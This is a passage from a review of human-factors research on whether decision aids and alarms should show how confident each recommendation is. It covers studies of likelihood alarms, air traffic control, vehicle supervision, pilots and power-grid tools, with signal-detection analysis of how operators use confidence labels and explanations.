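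Whether it is wrong to ignore a weak alert depends on the cost of a miss. In this experiment, ignoring yellow alerts was correct because 28 of the 34 containers flagged yellow were fine and a needless repair cost as much as a missed fault. If a missed fault cost five times as much as a needless repair, operators should respond to any alert with more than a one-in-six chance of being true. Yellow alerts, at 18%, would just meet that threshold. These experiments don't show whether people would then respond to them. If people still ignored them, the likelihood alarm would be dangerous in work where missed events matter most.

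The amber level looks more useful from this point of view. Someone who answers only red alerts will miss 16 faults in 100 containers, and someone who also answers amber will miss 7, though both make the same total number of errors. An operator with three levels can miss fewer faults only by answering yellow alerts, most of which are false.

Zirk and colleagues then tested whether people needed the levels. If people treat the bottom two levels as "ignore" and the top two as "act", a simple alarm that goes off only for the top two should work just as well. They gave each of 60 students one of four alarms, either one of the earlier three or a simple alarm with this stricter threshold, whose alerts were right 69% of the time. Everyone with the strict alarm answered every alert, and they missed significantly fewer faults than people with any of the other alarms, even though the strict alarm stayed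 green for more faulty containers. The four-level alarm improved sensitivity compared with the original simple alarm, but the three-level alarm did not significantly improve it.

This result weakens the case for showing strength, because much of the benefit in the earlier experiments could have come from a better threshold. Zirk and colleagues still regard the four-level alarm as a good compromise. By the same arithmetic, the strict alarm stays green for about 7 faulty containers in 100, and they doubt that designers who may be held responsible for a missed hazard will build a system that misses so many.

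A better reason to keep weak alerts is that they can prompt operators to check the raw data. In all these comparisons, the colour was the only information people had, so they could only obey a weak alert or ignore it. When Wiczorek and Manzey made the raw data available, participants checked it for 92% of the yellow alerts. A strict alarm would have given them no reason to look at many of those containers. Weak alerts are therefore worth showing mainly where operators have an option between obeying and ignoring them, such as checking the data.

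### Guidance for air traffic control

In *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Zingale and Woroch (2019) advise designers to show users how reliable or certain each recommendation is. They suggest green for more reliable advice and yellow for less reliable advice, or bars and circles that fill to different heights. They cite Sorkin and colleagues as saying that this information helps most in complex and busy work.

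Their main worry is that controllers will abandon a tool after seeing it fail without warning. They also cite an experiment in which users did not know that their aid was right 80% of the time. Some users accepted about 95% of its recommendations. Others accepted about 82%, roughly matching how often it was right, and did worse. If both groups chose at random which recommendations to reject, the first would be right 77% of the time and the second 69%. Telling people the aid's average reliability might stop them from matching it in this way, but that is different from showing them the strength of each recommendation, and the handbook often treats the two together.

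The handbook gives an example from daily work. When thunderstorms block departure routes, traffic managers can use a planning tool that draws on automated weather forecasts. The weather system continually scores the accuracy of its forecasts from 30, 60 and 120 minutes ago, and some managers display these scores to judge how much to trust the current forecast. The scores describe the system's recent record, not its confidence in the next forecast, but anyone can check them against the weather.

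Zingale and Woroch also advise designers to offer a recommendation only if it is at least 70% reliable. The research they cite for this figure is about the average reliability of whole systems, such as alerts that proved useful at 70% to 75% accuracy. It's not obvious how to apply the rule to a system whose reliability varies from case to case. The Recommender that Tatasciore and colleagues used was 75% reliable overall and would pass as a whole, but applying the rule to each recommendation would remove all of its "somewhat confident" advice, which was 60% reliable.

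The handbook suggests showing several options instead of one when a case is doubtful. This comes from an experiment by Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), reported in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, with 16 FAA staff and other volunteers with no experience of managing traffic flows. The participants had to reroute aircraft around bad weather while handling other tasks, using an aid that recommended either one route or three. Results were better with one recommendation when the aid was reliable, and with three when it was not.

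Half of these participants had also learned when to trust the aid, for example that one of its algorithms worked better for westbound flights and another for eastbound flights. A line of text on the screen showed which algorithm was running, so it worked as a rough strength indicator, but only for people with this training. The trained group did better than the others when the workload was high, and about the same when it was low. This is weak evidence because each group had only eight people, but it agrees with what Sorkin and colleagues found nearly thirty years earlier.

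The FAA later paid for a handbook on alarms and alerts, *Signal Design Handbook*, although its contents are not official FAA views. In it, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) cite an estimate that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control centres needed no action from the controller. They propose that a warning about two aircraft coming too close should show how likely this is, and cite Wiczorek and Manzey as evidence that such likelihood alarms help people divide their attention.

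A likelihood figure would not help with all of these unnecessary alerts. Many occur because the controller has already seen the problem and planned a solution that the system's predictions don't account for. The system would then show a high probability for a conflict the controller is about to prevent, and the controller would have good reason to disregard that figure.

Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin note that air traffic systems do not yet use graded alerts of the kind they propose. But the conflict probe, a tool in US en-route centres, already times its alerts by likelihood. If two aircraft are certain to come too close, it alerts the controller 20 minutes ahead. The lower the probability, the later the alert, with 15 minutes' warning at 50% and 10 minutes' for the least likely conflicts. Many doubtful conflicts will presumably resolve themselves before an alert is due. The drawback is that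 a controller who receives an alert 12 minutes ahead cannot tell whether the probability is low or one of the aircraft has only just changed course.

### Supervising automated vehicles

People who supervise automated vehicles remotely also have limited attention. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), estimates of how many such vehicles or robots one person can handle range from two to 12. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), Bogg and Birrell tested a display meant to show how likely each vehicle was to need help. Twenty-four participants watched videos from three, five, seven or nine vehicles at a time on a large screen and had to call a remote driver when a vehicle was stuck.

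Each video had a coloured border. Green meant that the vehicle was not stopped, amber that it had stopped but probably only briefly, and red that it might be unable to continue. The border turned amber once the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. The display also showed a timer and a short message, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights", to which the vehicle could add that it needed or might need assistance.

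Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert on one stop in each 15-minute session. Without it, participants were significantly more likely to call a driver, both in situations designed to require help and when a vehicle only needed time, for instance to let a passenger out. Bogg and Birrell had expected them instead to overlook more vehicles that needed help. The alert had reassured participants, which prevented unnecessary calls but also some that the vehicles may have needed.

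Bogg and Birrell explain this by a general urge to act when something seems unfinished, which the alert relieves by showing that the vehicle has registered the stop. The design also allows a simpler explanation. Participants had learned that green meant a moving vehicle, so a border that stayed green while a vehicle stood still for most of a minute may have looked like a fault. If so, they were right to be suspicious, and the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a broken indicator than to a missing one. The amber border was also only loosely related to the chance that a vehicle needed help, since it appeared after ten seconds whether the vehicle was at a red light or behind an accident.

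The text message had a stronger effect than the colour. Participants called a driver 92% of the time when the message requested one, and refrained 94% of the time when it did not. Bogg and Birrell recommend that vehicles send a confirming message when nothing is wrong and no message when their assessment is uncertain, so that the lack of a message prompts the operator to step in. Advocates of strength indicators want attention directed to the doubtful cases, and this design would do that only if the operator notices a missing message while watching up to eight other vehicles.

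## The case that strength changes agreement but not accuracy

Fighter pilots told researchers that they wanted decision aids to show the probability that each option was right and leave the choice to them. In *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, Endsley and Kiris (1993) tested whether showing these probabilities would change people's choices. They gave 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students ten tactical situations, each a still picture of a cockpit display with three options, such as attacking one target, several or all. The participants then worked through six driving problems, such as choosing a route when short of fuel and time.

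One group saw the system's probability for each option as a percentage. Other groups saw it as "high", "medium" or "low", as a thermometer-like bar, or as a rank from 1 to 3. A fifth group saw only the options. The groups' choices did not differ significantly. In the flying task, students picked something other than the best option 42% of the time and pilots 23% of the time. The students were equally likely to pick a low-probability option whether or not they could see the probability.

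This is odd, because the fifth group had no recommendation, while the other four could see which option the system favoured. Endsley and Kiris suspected that the students were guessing, distrusted the system or didn't care about the outcome. Pure guessing among three options would have produced about 67% wrong choices, so the students must have had some idea what to do. The experiment is better evidence that people can ignore advice altogether than that showing its strength makes no difference when they already use it.

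The probabilities did affect decision time, which averaged 10.0 seconds when they were shown as words, 12.9 when they were not shown and 14.7 when they were shown as percentages. These differences are less certain than the reported significance levels imply, because the test treated about 1,400 responses from 90 people as independent. Endsley and Kiris also describe an experiment by Selcon (1990) in which showing probabilities sped up decisions when the probabilities clearly differed but slowed them when the probabilities were close together. Endsley and Kiris concluded that designers might do better to look for a display that does not rely on probabilities.

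### Ratings for coloured dots

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used a much simpler task and told participants from the start that the aid was right 93% of the time. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in each image. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, and people working alone were right about 84% of the time.

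The aid displayed its judgement for one second before each image. In two of the three experiments it also showed a rating, as in "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the other it showed only the colour. Between 36 and 40 people took part in each experiment. The aid raised their d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without. In all three, people with the aid were right about 90% of the time, which is less often than if they had simply copied it.

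The ratings could have helped participants considerably. A participant who followed the aid whenever the rating was 0.5 or more, and used their own judgement on the other 14% or so of images, would have been right about 96% of the time. This figure can be calculated from how Bartlett and McCarley generated the ratings. Perfect use of the plain judgements would have come close, at about 95%, but it requires weighing one's own impression of every image against the aid's record. The ratings rule is much easier to apply, and Bartlett and McCarley mention a similar one as something participants might have tried.

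The scale may have been one obstacle. A rating of 2.14 corresponded to odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, but the participants had no way of knowing that. They also had to remember the number while they looked at the image. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have given up some accuracy to avoid this effort.

A better scale does not seem to solve the problem. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, repeated the task with the raw rating, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating, and in a further experiment with words, either alone or combined with a spatial display. Performance was similar in every format and well below the best possible. The result for likelihood ratios is the most telling, because someone who reads "39:1" already has the exact figure that Bayes' theorem calls for.

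In the 2017 paper, Bartlett and McCarley concluded that participants had probably ignored the ratings, but equal scores are not enough to establish that. Perfect use of the ratings would have raised d′ by only about 0.3 more than perfect use of the plain judgements. Their comparison of the first experiment, which had ratings, with the second, which did not, gave a 95% interval from a benefit of 0.27 to a harm of 0.41. This nearly rules out perfect use but is consistent with a small gain. People might also have followed highly rated judgements more readily without becoming more accurate, a kind of shift that Tatasciore and colleagues tested for directly.

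### Labels in the vehicle task

Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students each complete 200 missions with the Recommender. For 67 of them, every recommendation carried the label "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". The other 64 saw no labels. After each mission, the students learned whether the Recommender had been right and whether they had been right themselves, so those who saw labels could learn from experience how reliable the recommendations with each label were. All the students could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

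The experimenters also varied how much the display explained. For 100 missions, it showed little more than the weights the Recommender gave to travel time, fuel and visibility. For the other 100, it also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each of these, and bar graphs showed how it had adjusted each figure for conditions along the route. If the Recommender had failed to account for rain, for instance, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so an attentive student could spot the error.

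Tatasciore and colleagues assigned the labels to missions at random, keeping the numbers of correct and wrong recommendations fixed for each label, so missions with weak advice were no harder on average than those with strong advice. If students followed correct recommendations more often under one label than under the other, the label must have been the cause.

The table gives the averages for the two groups, and then for weak and strong advice within the group that saw labels.

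| | Group without labels | Group with labels | Weak advice | Strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response criterion (c) | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.3 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

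The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, in how much they trusted the Recommender, or in how usable they found it. Based on the hit and correct rejection rates, students chose correctly in about 84% of missions without labels and 85% with them. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they had been right about 83% of the time. They were only slightly more accurate with the Recommender's help, even after more practice, which left little room for the labels to make a difference.

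When the Recommender was "highly confident", the students who saw labels agreed with it more readily, decided faster and found the work easier. In this group, every difference between weak and strong advice was significant except the one in d′, which measures how well the students told the Recommender's correct advice from its mistakes.

The fuller explanations, by contrast, improved sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15. Students followed 91% of correct recommendations with them and 86% without, while the correct rejection rate barely changed. By the same calculation as before, the explanations added three to five right choices per 100. Students leaned towards strong advice by about as much whether or not they could see how the Recommender had reached its conclusion.

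### How much of the agreement came from the label

The students followed about 86% of strong advice and 63% of weak advice, a gap of 23 percentage points. (This figure and those that follow are calculations from group averages, so they are approximate.)

Most of that gap arose because strong advice was correct more often. A student who ignored the labels and followed 89% of correct recommendations and 28% of wrong ones would still have followed 83% of strong advice and 65% of weak advice, which accounts for about 18 of the 23 points. Compared with weak advice, strong advice raised the rate of following by only 4 points when the recommendation was correct and by 10 points when it was wrong.

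The students were right to lean towards strong advice, unless following a wrong recommendation does several times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. They caught 74% of the errors in weak advice and only 64% of those in strong advice, but just five of the 50 strong recommendations in each block of 100 missions were wrong. If they had treated strong advice the way they treated weak advice, they would have caught half an error more per block and overridden nearly two more correct recommendations.

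### Too little trust in strong advice

They should in fact have leaned towards it much further. The table compares their choices with the best criterion for each label:

| | Weak advice | Strong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Students followed it | 63% | 86% |
| Students chose correctly | 82% | 88% |
| Always following would be correct | 60% | 90% |
| Students' criterion | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Best criterion | −0.22 | −1.22 |

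With weak advice, the students did almost exactly as they should have, and their own judgement helped a great deal. They made about 41 right choices in 50 missions, against 30 for someone who always followed the advice. With strong advice they made about 44, against 45 for always following, so checking the recommendations left them slightly worse off than accepting every one unread.

The students spent about ten seconds per mission on strong advice, or more than eight minutes of each block. They saved less than two seconds per mission from the strong labels, which are supposed to free up attention. However, they had no other task to spend the time on, and they knew that each block contained five wrong recommendations to catch.

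Their caution might make sense if following wrong advice is worse than overriding correct advice. In each block, the students caught about three of the five errors in strong advice and overrode four of the 45 correct recommendations. If following wrong advice does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as overriding correct advice, the students' approach is better than following every recommendation. Many real control rooms would meet that condition.

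Even if the students considered one error worse than the other, that could not explain the whole pattern, because it should not change the distance between the two criteria. The best criteria for strong and weak advice are about 1.0 apart, but the students' were 0.3 apart, so they responded to the difference between the labels less than a third as much as they should have.

The dot experiments had produced a similar shortfall. After the aid classified an image as orange, participants had a criterion of −0.54 when the optimal one was −1.19, and after it classified an image as blue, the mismatch was about as large in the other direction. In both of these very different tasks, people with an aid that was right at least 90% of the time moved towards its advice about half as far as they should have.

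### Only five errors to catch

The figures for strong advice are less precise than those for weak advice. Each student saw only five wrong strong recommendations in a block, so rejecting one more or one fewer changed their correct rejection rate by 20 points. Scores also varied far more between students than they did for weak advice. With 67 students, the average is still accurate to within about seven points either way. The drop from 74% to 64% is too large and consistent to be chance.

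The function z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so the criterion can't be measured for a student who follows all five wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and colleagues made the usual correction of treating five out of five as four and a half, which moves extreme criteria closer to zero. A student who followed every strong recommendation would have received a criterion of −1.78, although the true value has no limit. The same student would have received a d′ of about 1.0, despite not telling good advice from bad.

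This correction could make the students look more cautious than they were, but probably not by much. Someone with the group's average d′ and the best criterion of −1.22 would still have scored about −1.21 on average after the correction, far from the students' −0.53. The distortion is larger for people whose own judgement is poor, who should almost always follow strong advice. The exact size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, but the correction cannot account for most of it.

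### Whether the effects cancel out

The labels had clear effects from mission to mission but none overall. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that this happened because each label appeared on half of the recommendations, so the extra agreement with strong advice roughly offset the reduced agreement with weak advice. Supporters of strength indicators can reply that nobody should expect the average to change if an indicator is meant to make people faster and more trusting on some missions and slower and more doubtful on others.

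This reply is sound for agreement, speed and workload. Their averages would probably have shifted if weak advice had been rare, and Tatasciore and colleagues propose testing that. But the effects on accuracy don't cancel in the same way. Following strong advice more readily and following weak advice less readily both improve accuracy, so the gains should add up.

These shifts in criterion improve accuracy very little. An operator with a d′ of 1.98 and a single criterion of −0.33, the averages for the group with labels, would make about one more right choice per 100 by switching to the students' two criteria, −0.53 for strong advice and −0.23 for weak. The best possible criteria would add about two. The group with labels made about one more right choice per 100 than the other group, as expected from the shift, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

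The experiment could also have missed a benefit in d′, even if every student had used the labels perfectly. Perfect use of labels like these would raise an operator's overall d′ by about 0.2. The group with labels scored 0.01 lower, but the spread of the scores gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.31 to 0.29, which includes a benefit of that size. The finding that labels did not improve accuracy therefore means only that they made no large difference, and no large difference was possible with these labels and plenty of time.

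Weak advice could also have helped by prompting people to examine the mission more closely. Tatasciore and colleagues expected this, especially with the fuller explanations, where a close look could reveal exactly what the Recommender had missed. The students spent 1.7 seconds longer on weak advice than on strong advice, but their d′ was only 0.07 higher, and the data are hard to reconcile with a true difference of more than about 0.2. With the fuller explanations, d′ was almost the same for weak advice (1.99) and strong advice (2.01). The students may have spent the extra time hesitating. This result is stronger evidence against strength indicators than the comparison between the groups, because closer checking was the most promising way for the labels to add more than one or two right choices per 100.

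### Later experiments

Telling people directly to check a recommendation seems to work no better than a confidence label. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), researchers at the University of Western Australia, where two of the three researchers behind the 2024 experiment work, again had people agree or disagree with recommendations about uncrewed vehicles. If a participant's trust was inappropriate, the system told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The paper reports no gain in accuracy from these instructions, with or without fuller explanations, though the explanations themselves helped again. If people don't catch more errors when the system tells them outright to check, it is less surprising that the label "somewhat confident" didn't help them catch more.

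Other experiments have varied the reliability of the whole aid instead of the strength of each recommendation. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance. This resembles the vehicle task, where the students used advice about as well as possible when it was right 60% of the time, but less well than they could have when it was right 90% of the time.

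*Leaving money on the table* (2025) confirmed the pattern with 127 people, each of whom did an easier or harder detection task with a more or less reliable aid. They used the aid least efficiently when it was most reliable and when the task was most difficult, the conditions in which it could have helped them most. As a result, they were substantially less accurate than they could have been. The paper's supplement, *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, derives the ideal from the same formula for the best criterion as the calculations above.

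These results suggest that people can rely too little on strong advice even when they are told it is strong. In the vehicle task, the students overrode about one in eleven correct strong recommendations, and the later experiments suggest that people's reliance on an aid generally lags behind its quality. An indicator that only tells people that some advice is very good leaves them to decide how much more to rely on it, which is the adjustment they make least well. Designers tend to fear that people will blindly obey a "highly confident" label, and the students did miss more errors when they saw one.

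## The case for showing reasons, or staying silent when advice is weak

An operator who sees the label "somewhat confident" learns that a recommendation may be wrong, but not where the mistake might be. This may be why the students in the vehicle task gained so little from spending longer on weak advice. Some people who doubt the value of strength indicators would instead show the reasons for a recommendation, or the evidence for several options, so that the operator has something to check. Others would have the system give advice only when it is likely to help.

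### Reasons with and without a recommendation

A reason helps an operator catch an error if the operator can check it against other information. Students in the vehicle task could compare the Recommender's graphs with the map, which is probably why the explanations improved accuracy and the confidence labels did not. The effect is modest. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a paper from the same laboratory at the University of Western Australia, estimates it at 0.43 standard deviations, based on earlier experiments.

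If the reasons are what help operators, a designer might keep them and drop the recommendation, which would also remove the temptation to accept it without checking it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). Participants chose vehicles with no additional information, a medium amount or a high amount, and everyone did some missions with a recommendation and some without. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the medium display in this laboratory's task shows how the system weighs and compares the vehicles, and the high one adds the system's projections.

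Gegoff and colleagues expected extra information to help most when there was no recommendation, because people would then have to work through the information themselves. Instead, it significantly improved people's choices only when a recommendation came with it. Recommendations also made choices faster and more accurate overall, even though the system was sometimes wrong.

However, participants who received recommendations were worse at judging whether the system's information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues infer that people examine the information more closely when they are not given a recommendation. Participants without recommendations still did not make better choices, possibly because an operator who notices a wrong figure must still work out which vehicle is better, and a recommendation that is usually right does that for them.

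In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), fuller explanations improved accuracy only for participants with better attention control, which is roughly the ability to stay focused on what matters.

### Explaining the rule in advance

Designers can also explain a system before the work starts, which takes up no room on the screen. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with 72 students who steered a simulated ship to avoid another ship, while an aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right. The students had learned that the rules of the road favour turning right, to pass behind the other ship. In an earlier study, people had often rejected advice to turn left even when left was safer. This time, Caskade took the rule into account along with safety and efficiency, and the researchers explained this in the instructions. The students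 followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, which Pharmer and colleagues compare with 48% in the earlier study.

This is weak evidence for explanations. The algorithm changed along with the instructions, and the comparison is between two separate studies, without random assignment. The paper's introduction also gives a different earlier figure for left turns, 63%. If both figures measure the same thing, 63% would mean that nothing improved. The paper is also inconsistent about safety, reporting an improvement after the first experiment but none in its general discussion.

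A second experiment, with 56 students, did use a control group. Half of the students saw Caskade's confidence beside each recommendation and half did not. The table covers the 32 recommendations to turn, and its last column averages both groups.

| Problem | Displayed confidence | Correct recommendations | Students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
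| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |

The confidence figures had no significant effect on how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted Caskade. Students followed 75% of recommendations with the figures and 72% without. They followed wrong recommendations more often with the figures (61%) than without (51%), though that difference could easily be chance in groups this small.

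The display gave the students little help in telling strong advice from weak, though Pharmer and colleagues present their result as a failure of confidence displays. The confidence figures differed by 15 points at most, while the share of correct recommendations ranged from 58% to 100%. Even the lowest figure was well above 50%, so a student with no firm opinion had no reason to reject any recommendation. The students still followed less advice on hard problems, presumably because they could see that the problems were hard or had learned from feedback that Caskade often got them wrong.

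Evidence from air traffic control is thinner. In 2019, researchers at Delft University of Technology had 16 people handle simulated traffic with automated advice on resolving conflicts. One group saw the variables the automation used, and the other had a display from which they could infer them. The groups did not differ significantly in how much advice they accepted, in workload or in frustration. Because both displays gave some insight into the automation's reasoning and the sample was small, the result is weak evidence on whether giving reasons is better than giving none. Both groups could also preview the automation's solution beside their own, but neither made full use of this, which shows that people may not use what a designer provides.

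### Mistakes that leave no trace on the screen

Reasons are least useful when the system has left something out altogether. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots deal with three simulated emergencies in which they had to choose another airport. A tablet listed the nearby airports with their runways, weather and other facts, and each pilot used one of four versions:

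- The plain version showed only the facts.
- Another recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. It marked in yellow or red every criterion that an airport barely met or failed to meet, so the recommendations came with reasons.
- A version with continuous support gave no recommendations but marked possible problems at airports throughout the flight.
- The combined version marked problems during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

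In the last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended Hanover. Many other aircraft would divert there too, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had run out of room. The system did not consider traffic, and the pilots had learned beforehand that it considered nothing outside the table.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
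| Plain | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations with reasons | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations clearly misled pilots compared with the plain table. The other differences could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations. The coloured marks in the continuous support also steered some pilots toward the wrong choice. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red, and pilots who considered the wetness harmless still found the colour hard to ignore.

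The marks were accurate but incomplete, and they drew attention to runways when the problem was traffic. Unlike the students in the vehicle task, the pilots had nothing on the screen that could show them the mistake. Only two of the eight pilots who received recommendations thought of traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

In the interviews, three pilots wondered why the system gave a certain recommendation, while 17 wanted to know exactly what it took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach. That suggests a simpler kind of explanation, a statement of what the system did and did not consider. The general warning about the table did not make most pilots think of traffic, but a note beside Hanover reading "traffic not considered" might have.

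### Persuasive reasons

Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can also bias people towards agreeing with advice. Suppose explanations lead operators to follow four more recommendations in every 100, regardless of whether the advice is correct. If 75% of recommendations are correct, operators gain three right choices and lose one. They make two more right choices per 100 overall, even though they follow more wrong advice and are no better at spotting it. But if following wrong advice does more than three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the explanations do more harm than good.

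An average gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that reasons work as intended. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) in which transparency improved accuracy and speed but also made people depend more on the automation. If the aid is reliable, greater dependence could explain some of the gain in accuracy.

### Evidence for and against several options

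A tool can make its reasons less one-sided by giving them for more than one option. GridOptions, used by the grid company TenneT in the Netherlands and Germany, does this for operators who must prevent overloaded power lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision aid in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage grid. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and searches for effective changes to the grid that differ from one another. The operator then sees evidence for and against a range of these changes.

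Such a display can show separately the merits of a plan that a single strength bar would merge. One plan might remove more of the overload while another is simpler to carry out, and an operator who knows that colleagues at a substation are busy may reasonably prefer the simpler plan. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that this approach draws on operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements of operators' decisions to support it.

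Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, point out that help still goes only one way, from the tool to the operator. They propose letting operators change the constraints and ask for new options. For instance, an operator could fix the layout of one substation and have the system search again for the best use of another. Operators could then add knowledge that the system lacks, as the pilots at Hanover needed to do.

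### Whether there is time to read reasons

In the vehicle experiments, Gegoff and colleagues found that additional information made people faster, and in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* fuller explanations also shortened decision time and reduced workload. The displays probably saved time by doing comparisons that participants would otherwise have done in their heads. These results give little support to the objection that a controller with two minutes to separate two aircraft cannot study the reasons for a recommendation.

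A bare recommendation can also take time to use, because a careful operator has to check it. In the medical emergency that Zhang and colleagues simulated, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those who saw only recommendations, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Many of the pilots with the combined version had already chosen a suitable airport during normal flight, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

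Preparation works only if it fits the emergency. When an engine failed, pilots spent several minutes securing it, and by then the aircraft had moved, so they had to look again. In the Hamburg scenario, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing but needed an airport near their destination.

Koster and colleagues work on a tool built around options, but they too would narrow the choice when grid operators have no time to compare plans. A day ahead, operators have time but the forecasts disagree, so several families of plans are worth exploring. Once a line has failed, the situation is clear and time is short, so in their proposed design the system quickly searches for one plan that the operator can adopt.

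### Learning when to advise

Advising selectively gives operators less to read. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, argue that when advice contradicts what a person already thinks, the person must spend time and effort reconciling the two. If this happens too often, people may stop listening. A system should therefore give advice only when the expected benefit outweighs that time and effort, taking into account how likely the person is to accept the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method only on simulated people.

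In the vehicle task, the operator from earlier examples, with a d′ of 1.76, makes about 81 right choices in 100 without advice. If the operator chooses first and weak advice (60% likely to be correct) then contradicts that choice, the operator is right about three times in four. If the contradicting advice is strong (90%), the advice is right about two times in three. When its advice contradicts the operator, the system should therefore show it only if it is strong.

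If half of the advice were weak and half strong, the system would interrupt on about 13 missions in 100. An operator who accepted its advice every time it interrupted would make 85 or 86 right choices. That is about as many as someone who saw all 100 recommendations without strength labels, and one or two fewer than someone who used the labels perfectly. The calculation assumes that the operator and the system make mistakes independently. This approach also requires the operator to decide before hearing from the system, which takes time.

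*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this order of events with 1,096 online participants. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and predicted how likely each defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. A risk algorithm made its own prediction, and a separate program determined whether the participant saw it.

Noti and Chen trained that program on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment in which the real outcomes were known. They marked each case "advise" if the algorithm's prediction was closer to the outcome than the person's, and "do not advise" otherwise. The program learned to predict this mark from the two predictions and the description of the defendant. The algorithm's confidence alone is not enough to decide when to advise, because even confident advice is useless to someone who has already reached a better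 answer.

Other participants received advice always, never, at random or only when the algorithm really was closer to the truth. The last condition is impossible in practice because it uses the actual outcome, but it shows how much improving the timing of advice could help. The score in the table is one minus the average squared error. In the last two columns, a prediction above 30% counts as high risk.

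| Advice | Score | Advice adopted exactly | Violators rated low risk | Others rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 36% | 53% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| Learned timing | 0.781 | 74% | 51% | 23% |
| Perfect timing | 0.825 | 72% | 38% | 20% |

People did slightly better when the system had learned when to give advice than when it always gave advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so by this measure people with the selective system still did slightly worse than if they had copied every prediction. They did better than the algorithm on a simpler score that does not square the errors.

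They also rated far fewer harmless defendants as high risk, but they missed more of those who went on to violate their terms. If a selective system for air traffic conflicts had the same effect, controllers would make fewer needless interventions but miss more conflicts, and few of them would consider that an improvement.

Participants accepted advice more readily when they got less of it. They adopted 31% of constant advice but 68% of random advice, even though the random advice was no better timed. Among those who received random advice, the ones who happened to receive less tended to adopt a larger share of it, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people grow used to frequent advice and stop noticing it, but their experiment could not confirm the cause.

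Giving advice less often did not help by itself. People who received advice on randomly chosen cases responded to it strongly but still scored lower than people who always had advice. A stronger response helps only if the advice arrives on the right cases. Still, removing weak advice might lead operators to take strong advice more seriously, which the label "highly confident" did only to a small extent.

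### Stepping in after a poor decision

Air traffic controllers under pressure sometimes create a new conflict while solving another, as several participants did in a Delft experiment, *Effects of Transparency on the Acceptance of Automated Resolution Advisories* (2014). IJtsma, Borst and colleagues built a system that recommended solutions only after a controller did this (*Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, 2022). After each command, the system counted the pairs of aircraft on course to come too close within five minutes. If the command had added more such pairs than the best of four alternatives would have, the system recorded a poor decision. Depending on the setting, it began recommending solutions after one, two or three poor decisions, and stopped 30 seconds later.

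Eighteen students and staff took part, and the analysis covers 16 of them. With the most sensitive setting, which was active 24% of the time, participants created significantly fewer new conflicts and needed fewer heading changes than without help. They accepted about 85% of the recommendations overall.

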